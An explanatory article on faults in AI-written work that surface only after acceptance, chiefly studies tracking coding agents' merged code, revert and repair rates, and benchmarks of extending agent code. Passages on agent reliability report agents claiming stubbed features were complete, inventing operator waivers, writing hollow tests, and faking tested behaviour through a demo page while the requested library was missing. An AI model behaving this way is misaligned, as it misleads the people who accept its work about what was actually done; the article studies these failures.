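# Faults in AI work that appear only after the work has been accepted

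## What acceptance of a piece of AI work can and cannot show

People now give AI systems whole pieces of work, such as a change to a program, a research report, a pension plan, or an answer about a symptom. Somebody looks at the result and accepts it, but some faults appear only later, when the code proves hard to change or a reader looks up a source and finds that it does not exist. The harm from faulty financial or medical advice may take years to appear. Human work has always had faults like these, but AI systems can produce work much faster than people can check it.

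*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of this pattern from software. The researchers removed the bodies of some functions from a working project and asked a coding agent, an AI system that edits a software repository and submits the change itself, to rewrite them. If the result passed the project's existing tests, they asked for a further change that built on it. In one TypeScript project, the agent's rewrite gave an option in the interface a "disabled" property that the human developers' version did not have. The existing tests passed, but clicking the option no longer opened its dialog box. In the second step, the agent gave the same property to a newly added option, and all nine tests of the follow-up change failed because the expected dialog never appeared.

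The *principal* is the person or organisation that delegates the work and decides whether to accept it, and *sign-off* is the act of accepting it as done. No person signed off the TypeScript change; passing the existing tests took the place of sign-off. A *latent fault* is a fault present at sign-off that the principal's checks did not reveal, such as the stray property. The *lag* is the time between sign-off and when somebody notices the fault or the bad result. In the example, it lasted one further change.

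Procurement law has long used similar ideas. *46.101 Definitions*, part of the US federal purchasing rules, defines acceptance as the act by which an authorised representative takes ownership of supplies, or approves services, for the government. The rules also allow conditional acceptance, in which the government takes incomplete work that the contractor must finish by a set date. Any defect that exists at acceptance is either latent or patent. The law firm Cohen Seglias, summarising rulings, treats a defect as latent only if a reasonable inspection would have missed it. In a 1973 case, a contract appeals board held that a defect was patent because the government could have discovered it "without undue effort". A defect the government knew about is also patent, however hard it would have been to find.

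The term "latent fault" in AI work is broader than the legal term "latent defect", because it includes faults that a reasonable inspection would have caught. The legal distinction determines who pays, but a principal who skipped a check has a broken program either way.

### Three ways for accepted work to end badly

When a problem appears after the work has been accepted, sometimes the principal could have found the fault earlier but did not look. Some faults appear only when people use the work or build on it. In other cases, the work was sound and later events spoiled the result.

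Nobody seems to have checked for the disabled option, since a person who ran the program and clicked on it would very probably have noticed the fault. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes several similar faults. Agents reported features as complete when they had written only a stub. They often claimed that the human operator had waived a feature when the plan contained no such waiver. Some of the tests they wrote checked only that the program accepted a command-line option, not that the option did anything. A principal who counts passing tests will miss this last fault, but anybody who reads the test or tries the option will find it.

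The remedy is more inspection, but its value depends on who or what inspects. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked ten current models to judge finished implementations. Half were wrong, and the other half were correct versions of the same requests by the same authors. The models were right 53% of the time. The lenient ones accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations, and the strict ones rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. So asking another model whether the work is correct adds very little, at least with the information those reviewers had. The study of agent-written programs points to evidence that does not come from the implementing agent: tests from the original project, manual testing and realistic workloads.

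Other faults do no harm until somebody extends the work. In a Go example from Patel and colleagues, the developers' function stored the latest heartbeat (a periodic signal that a system is alive), but the agent's version returned without storing it. The existing tests still passed, and the fault appeared when the follow-up change returned an empty heartbeat date. *Needle in the Repo* (2026) gives a purer case, in which an agent extends a function called "add" to more and more types of number. One common solution is to write a separate definition for each type. Every functional test passes and the sums are correct, but each new type will need another definition and a change to the library's interface. Whether that counts as a fault depends on whether anyone will ever want a new type, which the principal may not know when accepting the work.

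Inspection can catch some of these faults if it checks for the right things, and *Needle in the Repo* does this by checking the structure of the code. General-purpose measures of code quality look less useful. Patel and colleagues studied cases where an agent's second step succeeded on one version of the code and failed on the other, with one version written by a human and the other by an agent. Four standard measures of the first change's complexity and length were essentially no help in predicting which version the second step would succeed on.

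The remaining check is trial use. Cuadron and Gupta advise users to run a feature before requesting the next one that depends on it. In their experiment, a request failed about twice as often when it started from a broken repository, but a mistake that had been repaired did no further harm. However, a short trial can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault shows in one use out of every 1,000, a trial of 100 uses has about a 90% chance of missing it, and it takes about 3,000 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A trial also reveals faults only in the uses that somebody thought to try.

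It is not yet clear which of these two sorts of fault does more damage in code. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents do the same later tasks starting from developers' code and from the agents' own earlier code. The agents' code put them at a disadvantage, mainly because it already failed some of the earlier tests. Where the inherited code passed all of those tests, and the next task still needed doing, the disadvantage disappeared. This suggests that inspecting the work matters more than worrying about hidden design flaws. But the researchers hid the tests from the agents, and a real principal would have had to write equally good ones. Patel and colleagues kept only changes that passed the existing tests, and still found that agents did worse on agent-written code in most of their comparisons.

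Work with nothing wrong in it can also lead to a bad result. A plan to hold savings in a broad share fund may be sound in January and look terrible after a crash in March. A treatment that helps nine patients in ten will still fail some patients. A correct program can stop working when an outside service changes its interface a month after sign-off. No inspection would have helped, and a trial would have helped only if it happened to run long enough.

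In such cases the principal needs to follow up on outcomes and allow for luck. Suppose sound advice turns out well 80% of the time, poor advice turns out well 60% of the time, and half of all advice is sound. After one bad outcome, the chance that the advice was poor rises from 50% to 67%. A third of bad outcomes therefore come from sound advice, while most poor advice ends well and nobody complains about it. A single client's result is weak evidence either way, and telling apart two advisers with those success rates, at the usual statistical standards, takes roughly 80 clients each. A fair judgement needs many cases, something to compare them with, and a record of what the adviser could have known at the time.

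### Who finds out, and when

The lags below are rough orders of magnitude, not measurements.

| Kind of work | Typical lag | Who notices | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Minutes, if the next change depends on it; years, for a path that rarely runs | The next developer or agent to work on it, or a user | The team that maintains the program, and its users |
| Reports | Days to months, until someone follows up a source or acts on a figure | A reader with a reason to check, such as an opponent or a reviewer | The principal who put their name to it, and readers who relied on it |
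| Financial advice | Months for a tax error; decades for a pension plan | The client, a tax authority or a later adviser | The client and the client's dependants |
| Medical advice | Hours for a bad drug combination; years for a missed disease | The patient or the next clinician | Mostly the patient |

The person who notices a fault is often not the person who accepted the work, and may have no way to tell them. A user who meets a bug does not know which change caused it, and a clinician who finds an advanced tumour may never learn that a chatbot called the first symptom harmless. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the work was sound, and it is weaker still when faults take longer to appear.

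Code at least has a record of every later change, so researchers can follow merged code (code that a project has accepted) for months. But somebody still has to notice the fault. When Cuadron and Gupta left agents alone for 20 requests in a row on the same repository, the agents repaired only 14–33% of the tests that had started to fail, and the rest would have kept failing if nobody else had looked.

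### Judgements at handover as training data

Judgements at sign-off also shape language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common stage of their training. Human raters compare two or more outputs for the same request and pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to those preferences. It gives each output a score r, and in the usual form the predicted probability that a rater prefers output A to output B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. The rater's choice is normally a *handover rating*, made at sign-off before anyone knows the work's consequences. A *hindsight rating* is made after the rater has seen consequences,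 real or simulated. Handover ratings are quicker and cheaper to collect, but they can reward work that merely looks good.

An automatic test suite, like a rater, evaluates the work at handover, and it covers only what its writers had thought of by then. In the TypeScript project, the change that broke the dialog passed the developers' own tests.

Tests that agents write for themselves are weaker still. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a feature over several stages, compared the agents' own tests with a hidden suite. When the previous stage had passed the hidden suite, 28.7% of the agents' passing self-tests came from a stage that failed the hidden suite. When the previous stage had failed, 75.5% did. An agent that starts from broken code can evidently write tests that fit the broken code.

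### The question for AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people want, and researchers disagree about whose wants, and which ones, the systems should pursue. Paul Christiano, in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), calls a system aligned with its operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He treats working out what is right as a separate problem. Seth Herd, in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), argues that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system with human-level abilities in all areas) should follow instructions and check what its principal means by them. Developers would then not have to specify human values precisely, and the principal could correct the system as it worked. In a follow-up, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*,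 Herd says this is harder than he first thought, but still probably easier than fully aligning a system with human values.

Part of the appeal of aligning AI with a principal's intentions is that they seem easier to check than human values, since the principal knows what they asked for and can look at what they got. But a reader commenting on Herd's first essay noted that when an answer can't be checked easily and immediately, such as which politician to elect, the system can give either the true answer or the one the person wants to hear, and the person may have no quick way to tell which they got. Late faults create the same difficulty in ordinary work. Someone who asks for a new feature usually also wants a program that the next feature will not break, and someone who asks for a pension plan wants an income in thirty years. A late fault doesn't necessarily mean that the system was trying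 to do something else, since even an honest and careful assistant makes mistakes. But if the principal can check the work only at sign-off, it is unclear how far passing that check shows that the system did what they intended.

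## Tracking AI-written code after it is merged

A principal can keep checking code after sign-off. Most software projects keep their files in a repository under a version control system such as Git, which stores every change (a *commit*) with its date, author and a short message. A developer or coding agent usually proposes work as a *pull request*, a set of commits that others can review and discuss. Merging the pull request is the sign-off, and the repository also records any later changes to the same lines.

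Several research groups have used these records to study whether agents' code holds up as well as people's. Their findings conflict, partly because the groups count different things.

### Four things to count

*Churn* is the rewriting or deletion of code soon after it was added, typically within a few weeks. *Line survival* is how long each added line lasts before it is changed or deleted. Both are fairly easy to compute, but neither measures faults. A team that is still working out what it wants will often rewrite sound code. Code that nobody touches may be excellent, unused, or so hard to follow that people avoid changing it.

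*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) describes a commit that changed 128 lines written by the coding agent Devin. The commit message begins with "fix", but the commit only restyled the code so that it would pass the project's automatic checks. A survival count records all 128 lines as lost. When the researchers counted only edits to the code's structure, the number fell to 17.

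A *revert* is a commit that undoes an earlier one. It is better evidence that something went wrong, but people often repair a bad change instead of undoing it, and they sometimes undo good work because plans have changed.

*Corrective maintenance* means later changes that repair defects rather than add or adapt features. Counting these changes comes closest to counting latent faults, but a person or a program has to decide which changes were repairs, often from a one-line message. A repair that changes AI-written lines may also be fixing a fault that was somewhere else.

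### Allowing for code that is still young

A team that measures its code today has six months of history for some changes and a few weeks for others. Suppose it has merged 100 AI-written changes, and 10 of them need a fix within 60 days. Another 45 are only 60 days old, so the team doesn't yet know whether they will need a fix later. The other 45 are older, and 9 of them need a fix between day 60 and day 180.

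Dividing the 19 fixes by all 100 changes gives 19%, which is too low because it treats the 45 young changes that have not yet needed a fix as if they had reached day 180 without one. Excluding those 45 gives 19 fixes in 55 changes, or 35%, which is too high because it still counts any young changes that failed early.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate, a standard tool in medical research, counts each change for as long as it has been tracked. All 100 changes count for the first 60 days, and 90 of them (0.90) need no fix in that time. Only 45 count after that, and 36 of those (0.80) need no fix by day 180. The chance of needing no fix in either period is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, so an estimated 28% of changes need a fix by day 180. If the 45 newer changes go on to need fixes at the same rate as the older ones, they will add 9 fixes to the 19 already recorded, which also gives 28%.

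With real data, the calculation has one step for each date on which any change needs its first fix. Each step multiplies the running total by 1 − d/n, where n is the number of changes that the team is still tracking and did not have to fix before that date, and d is the number of those that need their first fix on that date.

This works only if recent changes go on to behave like older ones, which is doubtful for AI code because the recent changes often come from a newer model. A team that switched agents three months ago has no 180-day figure for the new agent and can't calculate one.

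Researchers usually compare two groups with a *hazard ratio*, which is how many times as often one group suffers an event as the other at any given time. Suppose that on some day developers change 1 in every 1,000 human-written lines that are still intact. A hazard ratio of 1.5 for agents' code means that they change 1.5 in every 1,000 of the agents' intact lines that day. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratio doesn't show how common the event is, so 1.5 can mean 3% of lines changed against 2%, or 41% against 30%.

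It is also an average over the whole period. In Rahman and colleagues' data, agents' lines survived slightly less well than people's in the first month, but better after about 45 to 60 days. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. Still, a three-week study and a six-month study of the same code could easily reach opposite conclusions.

### The claim that started the argument

GitClear, a company that sells code analytics, was early to suggest that people have to revise code sooner when AI helped to write it. Its reports covered millions of changed lines and described rising churn and duplication as AI assistants spread. GitClear has a commercial interest in people worrying about code quality, which doesn't justify dismissing its numbers but does make independent replication more important.

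A trend in total code churn cannot show who wrote the lines that people later rewrote. Suppose teams rewrite 5% of new code within two weeks in established projects and 15% in brand-new ones. If brand-new projects grow from a fifth of all new code to half of it, overall churn rises from 7% to 10%, even though neither rate has changed. AI might well be the reason people start more projects, but that would not mean AI writes worse code. Similarly, an increase in copied blocks could come from agents that repeat themselves, or from more projects that start from the same template.

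To attribute churn to AI, researchers need to know whether an agent or a person wrote each change, and to compare the two kinds of change in the same projects over the same months. They could do this on a large scale once agents began to open pull requests under their own names.

### Studies that compare agents with people

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked the lines of code that people and agents added to 182 open-source repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. They chose active projects with at least three months of pull requests from agents. They identified agents' commits by names, e-mail addresses and the signatures that some tools add. For each line, they found the later commit, if any, that changed or deleted it, and they sorted those commits by purpose.

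Overall, the agents' lines were modified at about the same rate as people's. The hazard ratio for any modification was 1.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.45, so the data fit anything from a 15% lower rate to a 45% higher one. More of the agents' lines survived to the end of the study (75.8%, against 65.6% of people's), but they were younger on average and so had less time to be modified, which is also why the 19% in the worked example was too low. The hazard ratio accounts for age and compares lines only within the same repository.

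Lines written by AI agents needed corrective maintenance at 1.49 times the rate of lines written by people (interval 1.05 to 2.12), though the lower end of that interval is close to no difference. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of people's, a difference of 13 lines in every 1,000. The gap opened in the first few weeks and then stayed roughly constant, which matters to anyone choosing a warranty period.

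Xia and Miller also ran automatic security scanners on each commit. Per line of source code, agents introduced 1.14 times as many warnings as people, and 1.51 times as many serious ones. A project could have run the same scanners before merging, so more inspection at sign-off could have revealed these faults.

When agents' share of a project's code rose by 10 percentage points, the odds that a commit in the following month was a repair were about 8% higher. The additional repairs might have fixed faults in the agents' earlier work. The two increases might also have coincided, since the use of agents was spreading throughout the year and the controls that the researchers list do not include a general trend over time.

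Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, looked at each product separately and counted reverts. The study covers 33,596 pull requests from five agents and 4,027 from people, all in repositories with more than 100 stars (a star is roughly a bookmark). These are the shares of merged pull requests with a revert within 90 days:

| Author | Merged pull requests | Revert within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
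| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | about 3,000 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance would explain. Even these two figures are less clear than they look, because Kraishan counted a revert whenever the file that a pull request changed most received a commit with a revert-style message within the next 90 days. That commit may have undone somebody else's work, and a file that 20 people edit will collect more of these commits than one that few people edit, whoever wrote the pull request. The method also misses reverts that touched only other files, and bad code that somebody rewrote without a revert-style message.

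The comparison also mixes different projects. The human pull requests come from 810 repositories, and only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests come from those repositories. So at least 8,000 of Codex's 17,756 pull requests belong to repositories with no human work in the comparison. People may use Codex on easier tasks, or on projects that rarely revert changes.

Kraishan found low churn for Claude Code too, with a median of 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people. But Claude Code's median pull request was nearly ten times as long as a person's. Most of the difference in churn seems to come from that extra length, because the difference in the raw number of follow-up commits was negligible.

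*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) tracked 508 whole files created by agents and 508 created by people, in 100 repositories, for at least six months. The study left out Codex because its commits do not carry its name. In the first month, the files created by agents received about half as many commits as those created by people, and the gap narrowed from the fourth month.

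They also found fewer bug fixes in the agents' files than in people's, the opposite of what Xia and Miller found. Bug fixes made up 11.7% of later commits to the agents' files and 16.8% of those to people's, which comes to about 0.36 and 0.56 fixes per file. The researchers warn against taking this as proof of quality, since developers may avoid code they find hard to understand, and some of the files may rarely run.

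Their best-known figure is that people made 83% of the later commits to the agents' files. People made an even larger share, 93%, of the later commits to human-written files, so agents did relatively more of the upkeep on their own code than on human-written code.

Two further studies, which Rahman and colleagues summarise, found worse results for agents than for people. Popescu and colleagues checked whether all the lines added in each commit were still unchanged after three days, one week and three weeks. People's commits stayed intact more often than those of each of the five agents studied, though the differences were small. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked whether each pull request was followed within 30 days by another that edited the same file and was a confirmed fix. The odds of such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's, and 69.6% of the fixes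 came from the same agent that had written the original.

### One body of code, 88 analyses

Rahman and colleagues tested how much of this disagreement comes from method by analysing the same code in different ways. They used 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests had added to 215 repositories, and followed them to the end of 2025. They varied choices such as how to track a line, which files to include, and whether to compare code across all projects or only within each one. Half of the resulting 88 analyses covered Devin, which developers give whole tasks. The other half covered Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which developers supervise to varying degrees.

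Devin's results show how much the choices matter. A ratio above 1 means developers modified its code sooner than human-written code. The first six rows compare code across all repositories.

| Analysis of Devin's code | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each line counts once | 0.90 | 0.43–1.89 |
| Each pull request counts once | 1.19 | 0.91–1.55 |
| Each block of consecutive lines counts once | 1.56 | 1.07–2.28 |
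| By line, without one very large pull request | 1.42 | 0.87–2.34 |
| By line, only pull requests with at least eight months of follow-up | 1.70 | 1.00–2.90 |
| By line, with third-party and generated files included | 0.39 | 0.15–1.04 |
| By line, only within the same repository | 1.06 | 0.41–2.08 |

A single pull request explains much of this. It added 36,537 lines, 42% of the lines Devin wrote in the dataset, and developers later changed fewer than 5% of them. Counting by line gives that one contribution more weight than hundreds of small ones.

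The 0.39 also has a mundane explanation. Projects often store copies of other people's code, or files that a program generates, and replace these files whole. In this dataset, 96% of the lines in such files came from people's pull requests, most of them in one bundled file. Developers appear to have modified 46.5% of human-written lines when these files are included, but only 25.0% when they are excluded. An analyst who left them in would conclude that Devin's code lasts far longer than people's.

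The intervals in the table allow for the fact that lines from the same repository tend to change together. For example, a commit that rewrites a 500-line file may reflect a single decision. If an analyst treats every line as separate evidence, the interval in the first row shrinks to 0.88–0.91, which looks like a firm result. Without the allowance, 15 of the 22 comparisons across repositories show developers modifying Devin's code sooner than people's. With it, only 3 do, which is no more than the researchers got after shuffling the labels at random.

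There is no reliable difference for Devin, but that is weak reassurance because only 31 repositories contained both Devin's code and human-written code. With so few, the researchers could have detected only a difference of about threefold or more within those repositories.

The supervised agents did better, and more consistently. Their code lasted longer than human-written code in 24 of the 44 analyses, about as long in 19, and a shorter time in 1. Copilot accounts for most of this advantage. Within the same repositories, developers were about a third less likely to modify a line written by Copilot at any given time than a line written by a person. This is good evidence against the idea that agents in general write throwaway code, but it doesn't show whether Copilot writes better code or gets simpler tasks.

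The finding that people do most of the upkeep also held under every way of counting. People made 87.7% of the commits that modified agents' code, compared with 96.9% of those that modified human-written code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues similarly reported that people do most of the follow-up work on agent-written code, and that when an agent does follow up, it is nearly always the one that wrote the code. Devin's follow-ups to its own code came a median of 2.8 days after the merge. In a sample of 20, 14 continued the original task or moved on to the next in a series of similar ones, so very early churn may often be unfinished work rather than repair.

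The evidence on repairs is less reliable because it depends on how the researchers sort commits. Rahman and colleagues tested keyword rules for commit messages and three language models against 618 commits that a person had labelled. The keyword rules scored 0.38 and the language models about 0.7, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people agreed with each other roughly as well as the models agreed with the labels. After correcting for the models' mistakes, the researchers found that about 24% of the commits that modified existing code were repairs, whether Devin, the supervised agents or people had written that code.

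A repeat of Xia and Miller's analysis on other data also found no significant difference in overall modification, with a hazard ratio of 0.92. For corrective maintenance, the ratio was 0.68 with labels based mainly on keywords and 1.37 with labels from language models, and neither was clearly different from 1. This does not refute Xia and Miller's result of 1.49, since 1.37 is close to it and their classifier agreed almost perfectly with a person on a sample of 100 commits. Agents' code may well need more repairs, as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also found, but the 49% estimate is too uncertain to use for budgeting.

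### Merging without review

The effect of agents' code varied widely between projects. Xia and Miller tested six characteristics that might explain why, and only the share of pull requests merged without any review stood out. For each additional 10 percentage points in that share, the hazard ratio for agents' code relative to people's was about 6% higher on average.

The result does not establish that review prevents late faults, because it covers modifications of every kind, and bug fixes are only a small part of those. The six characteristics together explained 6% of the variation between projects. Projects that skip review may differ in other ways. For instance, one person may be building a prototype and rewriting everything anyway. The paper also reports a similar association for weaker testing, but its table seems to show the opposite: the estimate was higher where tests made up more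 of the changed files, though not significantly.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software firm that cut back on human review. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer announced that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Between early 2025 and April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and by the end of that period the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. AI may not account for all of the rise; the study's main estimate is that it multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5.

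Human reviewers could not keep up, and the share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% before the target to 68% by the end. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated review grew from about 19% to 84%.

Even so, reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. In the 7 or 14 days after an AI-authored pull request, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. The company apparently did not merge a large amount of code that broke immediately.

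These measures could still have missed damage that took longer to appear. The company's pull requests had grown 3.1 times, so even a slightly lower revert rate probably meant more than twice as many reverts. Rapid growth also makes the revert rate look lower than it is. Suppose a company always reverts 2% of its changes, three months after merging them, while its output grows by 10% a month. Each month's reverts then come from the smaller output of three months earlier, so they equal only 1.5% of the current month's pull requests, and a longer lag would lower that figure further.

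The bug fixes are more worrying. After allowing for differences between developers, He and colleagues estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times while pull requests of all kinds grew 1.8 times. The extra fixes might have repaired new faults from AI or cleared a backlog of old ones. The researchers could not tell which because they had no records of the bugs themselves, and they accept that they cannot rule out a decline in quality. Reverts and quick fixes also could not show whether the code had become harder to extend. Testing that takes a controlled experiment.

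Automated reviewers looked at most of the firm's changes, so its experience also doesn't show what happens when code is merged with no review. A team that wants a better answer could send a random half of its low-risk AI-written changes to a human reviewer and track both halves for six months. That would remove the doubt about whether the projects that skip review were different to begin with.

### Measuring a team's own code

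Published averages are a poor guide to any single project. In one repository that Rahman and colleagues examined, developers later modified 17% of the supervised agents' lines and 93% of the human-written ones. In another, they modified 73% of the agents' lines and 1% of the human-written ones, though the agents had written only 30 lines there. A team that wants to know how its accepted AI work performs over time has to measure it, and can avoid most of the mistakes described above.

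1. Record the origin of each change when merging it: which agent and version wrote it, who reviewed it, what kind of task it was. This is hard to reconstruct afterwards. Rahman and colleagues estimate that 5.5% of the supposedly human pull requests in their data carried visible signs that AI had written the code or its description.
2. Decide in advance what counts as a failure. For latent faults, that means a repair or revert of something that was already wrong at the merge, and it leaves out restyling and new features. Link each repair to the change that caused it, and have two people label the same sample of commits to see how often they disagree.
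3. Follow lines by their content, through moves and renames, and remove third-party and generated files first. When Rahman and colleagues tracked lines by line number, only 36% of the modifications they recorded had really happened.
4. Count by change as well as by line, and check how much of the total comes from the few largest changes.
5. Compare AI-written changes with human-written ones of a similar kind, from the same repository and the same months.
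6. Draw a Kaplan-Meier curve for each agent version, and show how many changes are still under observation at each point. The right-hand end of such a curve often rests on a handful of old changes.
7. Report the number of repairs and the hours they took, as well as the rate. A lower rate on three times the output can still mean more work.

A small team will often have too few changes for a reliable comparison. Distinguishing a 10% repair rate from a 15% one at the usual statistical standards takes nearly 700 changes in each group, and more if many come from the same few projects. Until it has that many, a team will probably learn more by reading each late repair and asking which check at sign-off would have caught the fault.

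## Testing whether accepted code can be built on

A record of repairs shows where accepted code turned out to be wrong, but it rarely shows where working code made the next change slow, because people seldom file bug reports about that. Design shortcuts that make later changes slower or riskier are usually called *technical debt*. Their effects appear only when someone changes the code.

Suppose a shortcut saves three hours today but adds half an hour to every later change to the same module. After six changes the saving is gone, and each further change puts the project another half hour behind. The principal sees only the three hours saved at sign-off.

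A passing test suite doesn't measure how hard code will be to extend, because it only runs the program and checks the results. Suppose an agent is asked to write a tool that searches Python files. It can build assumptions about Python into every part of the tool and still pass every test, but it will have to rewrite the tool when the next request adds JavaScript and C++.

Code can pass almost all its tests even when the requested work is missing. In *Coding Agents Deliver What You Check, Not What You Requested*, a coding agent had to build a library (reusable code for other programs to call), and the researchers scored the result with 222 browser tests. When the agent could use the tests while it worked, it scored almost perfectly, but a demo page was producing the tested behaviour directly, and the library was either unused or missing.

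### Making the next change

A more direct test is to make a further change and see whether it works:

1. Get two versions of the same piece of work, one by a person and one by an agent, that both pass the same tests.
2. Choose a later task that depends on this work and has tests of its own.
3. Have the same agent do the later task twice, starting once from each version.
4. Repeat this for many pieces of work, and compare how often the later task succeeds.

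The later task, its tests and the agent are the same in both runs, so a consistent difference should come from the code underneath.

Matched pairs of this kind are hard to find. CodeThread, the framework behind Patel and colleagues' examples of the dialog box and the lost heartbeat, makes them from existing benchmarks. Each benchmark item contains a real project, an issue its developers resolved, and tests for the solution. Functions are deleted from the project, and the agent rewrites them from a language model's description. The developers' original code serves as the human version.

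The agent's version must pass the existing tests but fail all the tests for the later issue, which excludes cases where the agent has already partly resolved that issue. The same model then tries to resolve the issue from each version.

Patel and colleagues drew 1,377 items from four benchmarks, covering 78 repositories and ten programming languages. Their main comparison uses only the items where all four models produced a valid first step, which leaves 406. These are the totals across the four benchmarks:

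| Model | Solved on human code | Solved on its own code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 216 (53.2%) | 191 (47.0%) | −6.2 points |
| GPT-5 | 187 (46.1%) | 187 (46.1%) | 0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 (52.2%) | 173 (42.6%) | −9.6 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 (53.4%) | 192 (47.3%) | −6.2 points |

GLM 4.7 had the largest drop on a single benchmark, losing 13.1 points on SWE-Bench Pro, where changes are longer and often span several files. (It lost 13.8 points on another benchmark when every item it completed is counted, including those the other models did not complete.) The average drop was largest for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), at 8.2 points, and smallest for bug fixes, at 4.1.

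Human code did better in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, agent code did better in three, and one was a tie. The largest of agent code's three leads, 6.2 points for Claude, is a difference of one item on a benchmark with only 16 shared items. GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points on the same benchmark is a difference of two items.

Across all the runs, the two versions led to different outcomes in 454 cases, about a fifth of the comparisons. In 292 of these (64.3%), the model succeeded only with the human code. Each model tried each item only once per version, and an agent can easily solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so many of these differences are probably due to chance. But chance should favour neither version, and a split of 292 to 162 is far from even.

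### Why the agents' code did worse

Unlike standard complexity measures, differences in how the agent's code and the developers' code handled bad input or errors partly explained the failures. For example, an agent might add a check that rejects a value the original would accept, or substitute an empty value where the original would report an error. When a language model judge found a difference of this kind, the odds that the human version was the one to succeed were 1.83 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). A person checked 50 of the judge's labels and confirmed 48, and a different judge gave a similar result.

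This still explains only a small part of the gap. Patel and colleagues looked at 262 cases where the agent's first step differed meaningfully from the developers' code and only the developers' version led to success. A language model traced the failed test to that difference in 20.6% of cases and judged the failure unrelated in 74.4%.

A changed default is a latent fault in what the program does, not really technical debt, and the existing tests happened not to cover it. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that the disadvantage of agents' code disappeared once the code passed a set of hidden tests. A team that wants to avoid the CodeThread penalty may gain more from testing odd inputs than from limiting complexity.

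The experiment could exaggerate the penalty. The tests for the later issue come from a project that contained the human code, so they may depend on details that an equally sensible version lacks. The human code may also have been in the models' training data.

It could also understate the penalty, because the agents had little chance to make a bad design decision. They filled in functions whose names and inputs were already defined, using descriptions that listed the steps, and the chain ended after one further change. The models are about a year old, and newer ones have replaced them. Since each model built on its own code, GPT-5's result could mean either that it writes code that is easy to extend or that it is good at extending difficult code.

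### Many changes in a row

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) leaves the design entirely to the agents. It has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages. An agent starts with an empty folder and a specification. Each later stage adds requirements, which a new session has to meet with only the new specification and the code from the previous stage. The search tool is one of these problems. Its second stage adds JavaScript and C++, and its fifth adds three more languages.

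None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test, including those carried over from earlier stages, in 14.8% of the stages. An early mistake can keep causing those older tests to fail, so the researchers also scored each stage on its new tests alone, which raised the figure to 28.1%. The average cost of a stage more than doubled between the first stage and the last.

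The paper also measured how untidy the code became. *Erosion* is the share of a program's complexity in functions with more than ten independent paths through them. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns. Each measure rose in about three-quarters of the runs. In one program written by Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, partly because the agent repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options.

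The agents' code had an average verbosity of 0.44, compared with 0.19 in 473 open-source Python repositories, and an erosion of 0.68, compared with 0.34. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the repositories' histories. But the repositories are different programs, many of them large and mature, and a typical commit may be much smaller than a new stage of requirements. No agent extended a human solution to the same problem in any run. The benchmark therefore can't show that untidy code caused the later failures, since the later stages may have been harder.

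One of the paper's experiments gives some reason to doubt this. When the prompt listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages it solved also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Two other models also wrote tidier code, and they solved the same number of stages or slightly fewer. Tidier code might help in a program that changes for years, but it did not help the models solve more stages in these tests, which ran for three to eight stages.

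SWE-CI (Chen and colleagues, 2026) also follows agents through a series of edits. According to Patel and colleagues, the benchmark treats the share of tests that pass at later stages as evidence of how well early decisions support maintenance. But Orlanski and colleagues point out that its tasks come from the histories of mature public projects. The agents therefore start from a human design and may have seen the later versions in training.

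In *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2026), Hao He, Courtney Miller and colleagues report that adopting Cursor, an AI code editor, made development of open-source projects faster in the short term and their code more complex in the long term. If the extra complexity slows later work, a team that measures its speed in the first few weeks will overestimate the gain. The CodeThread results are a reason to test directly whether later work suffers, since standard complexity measures did not predict which later changes would fail.

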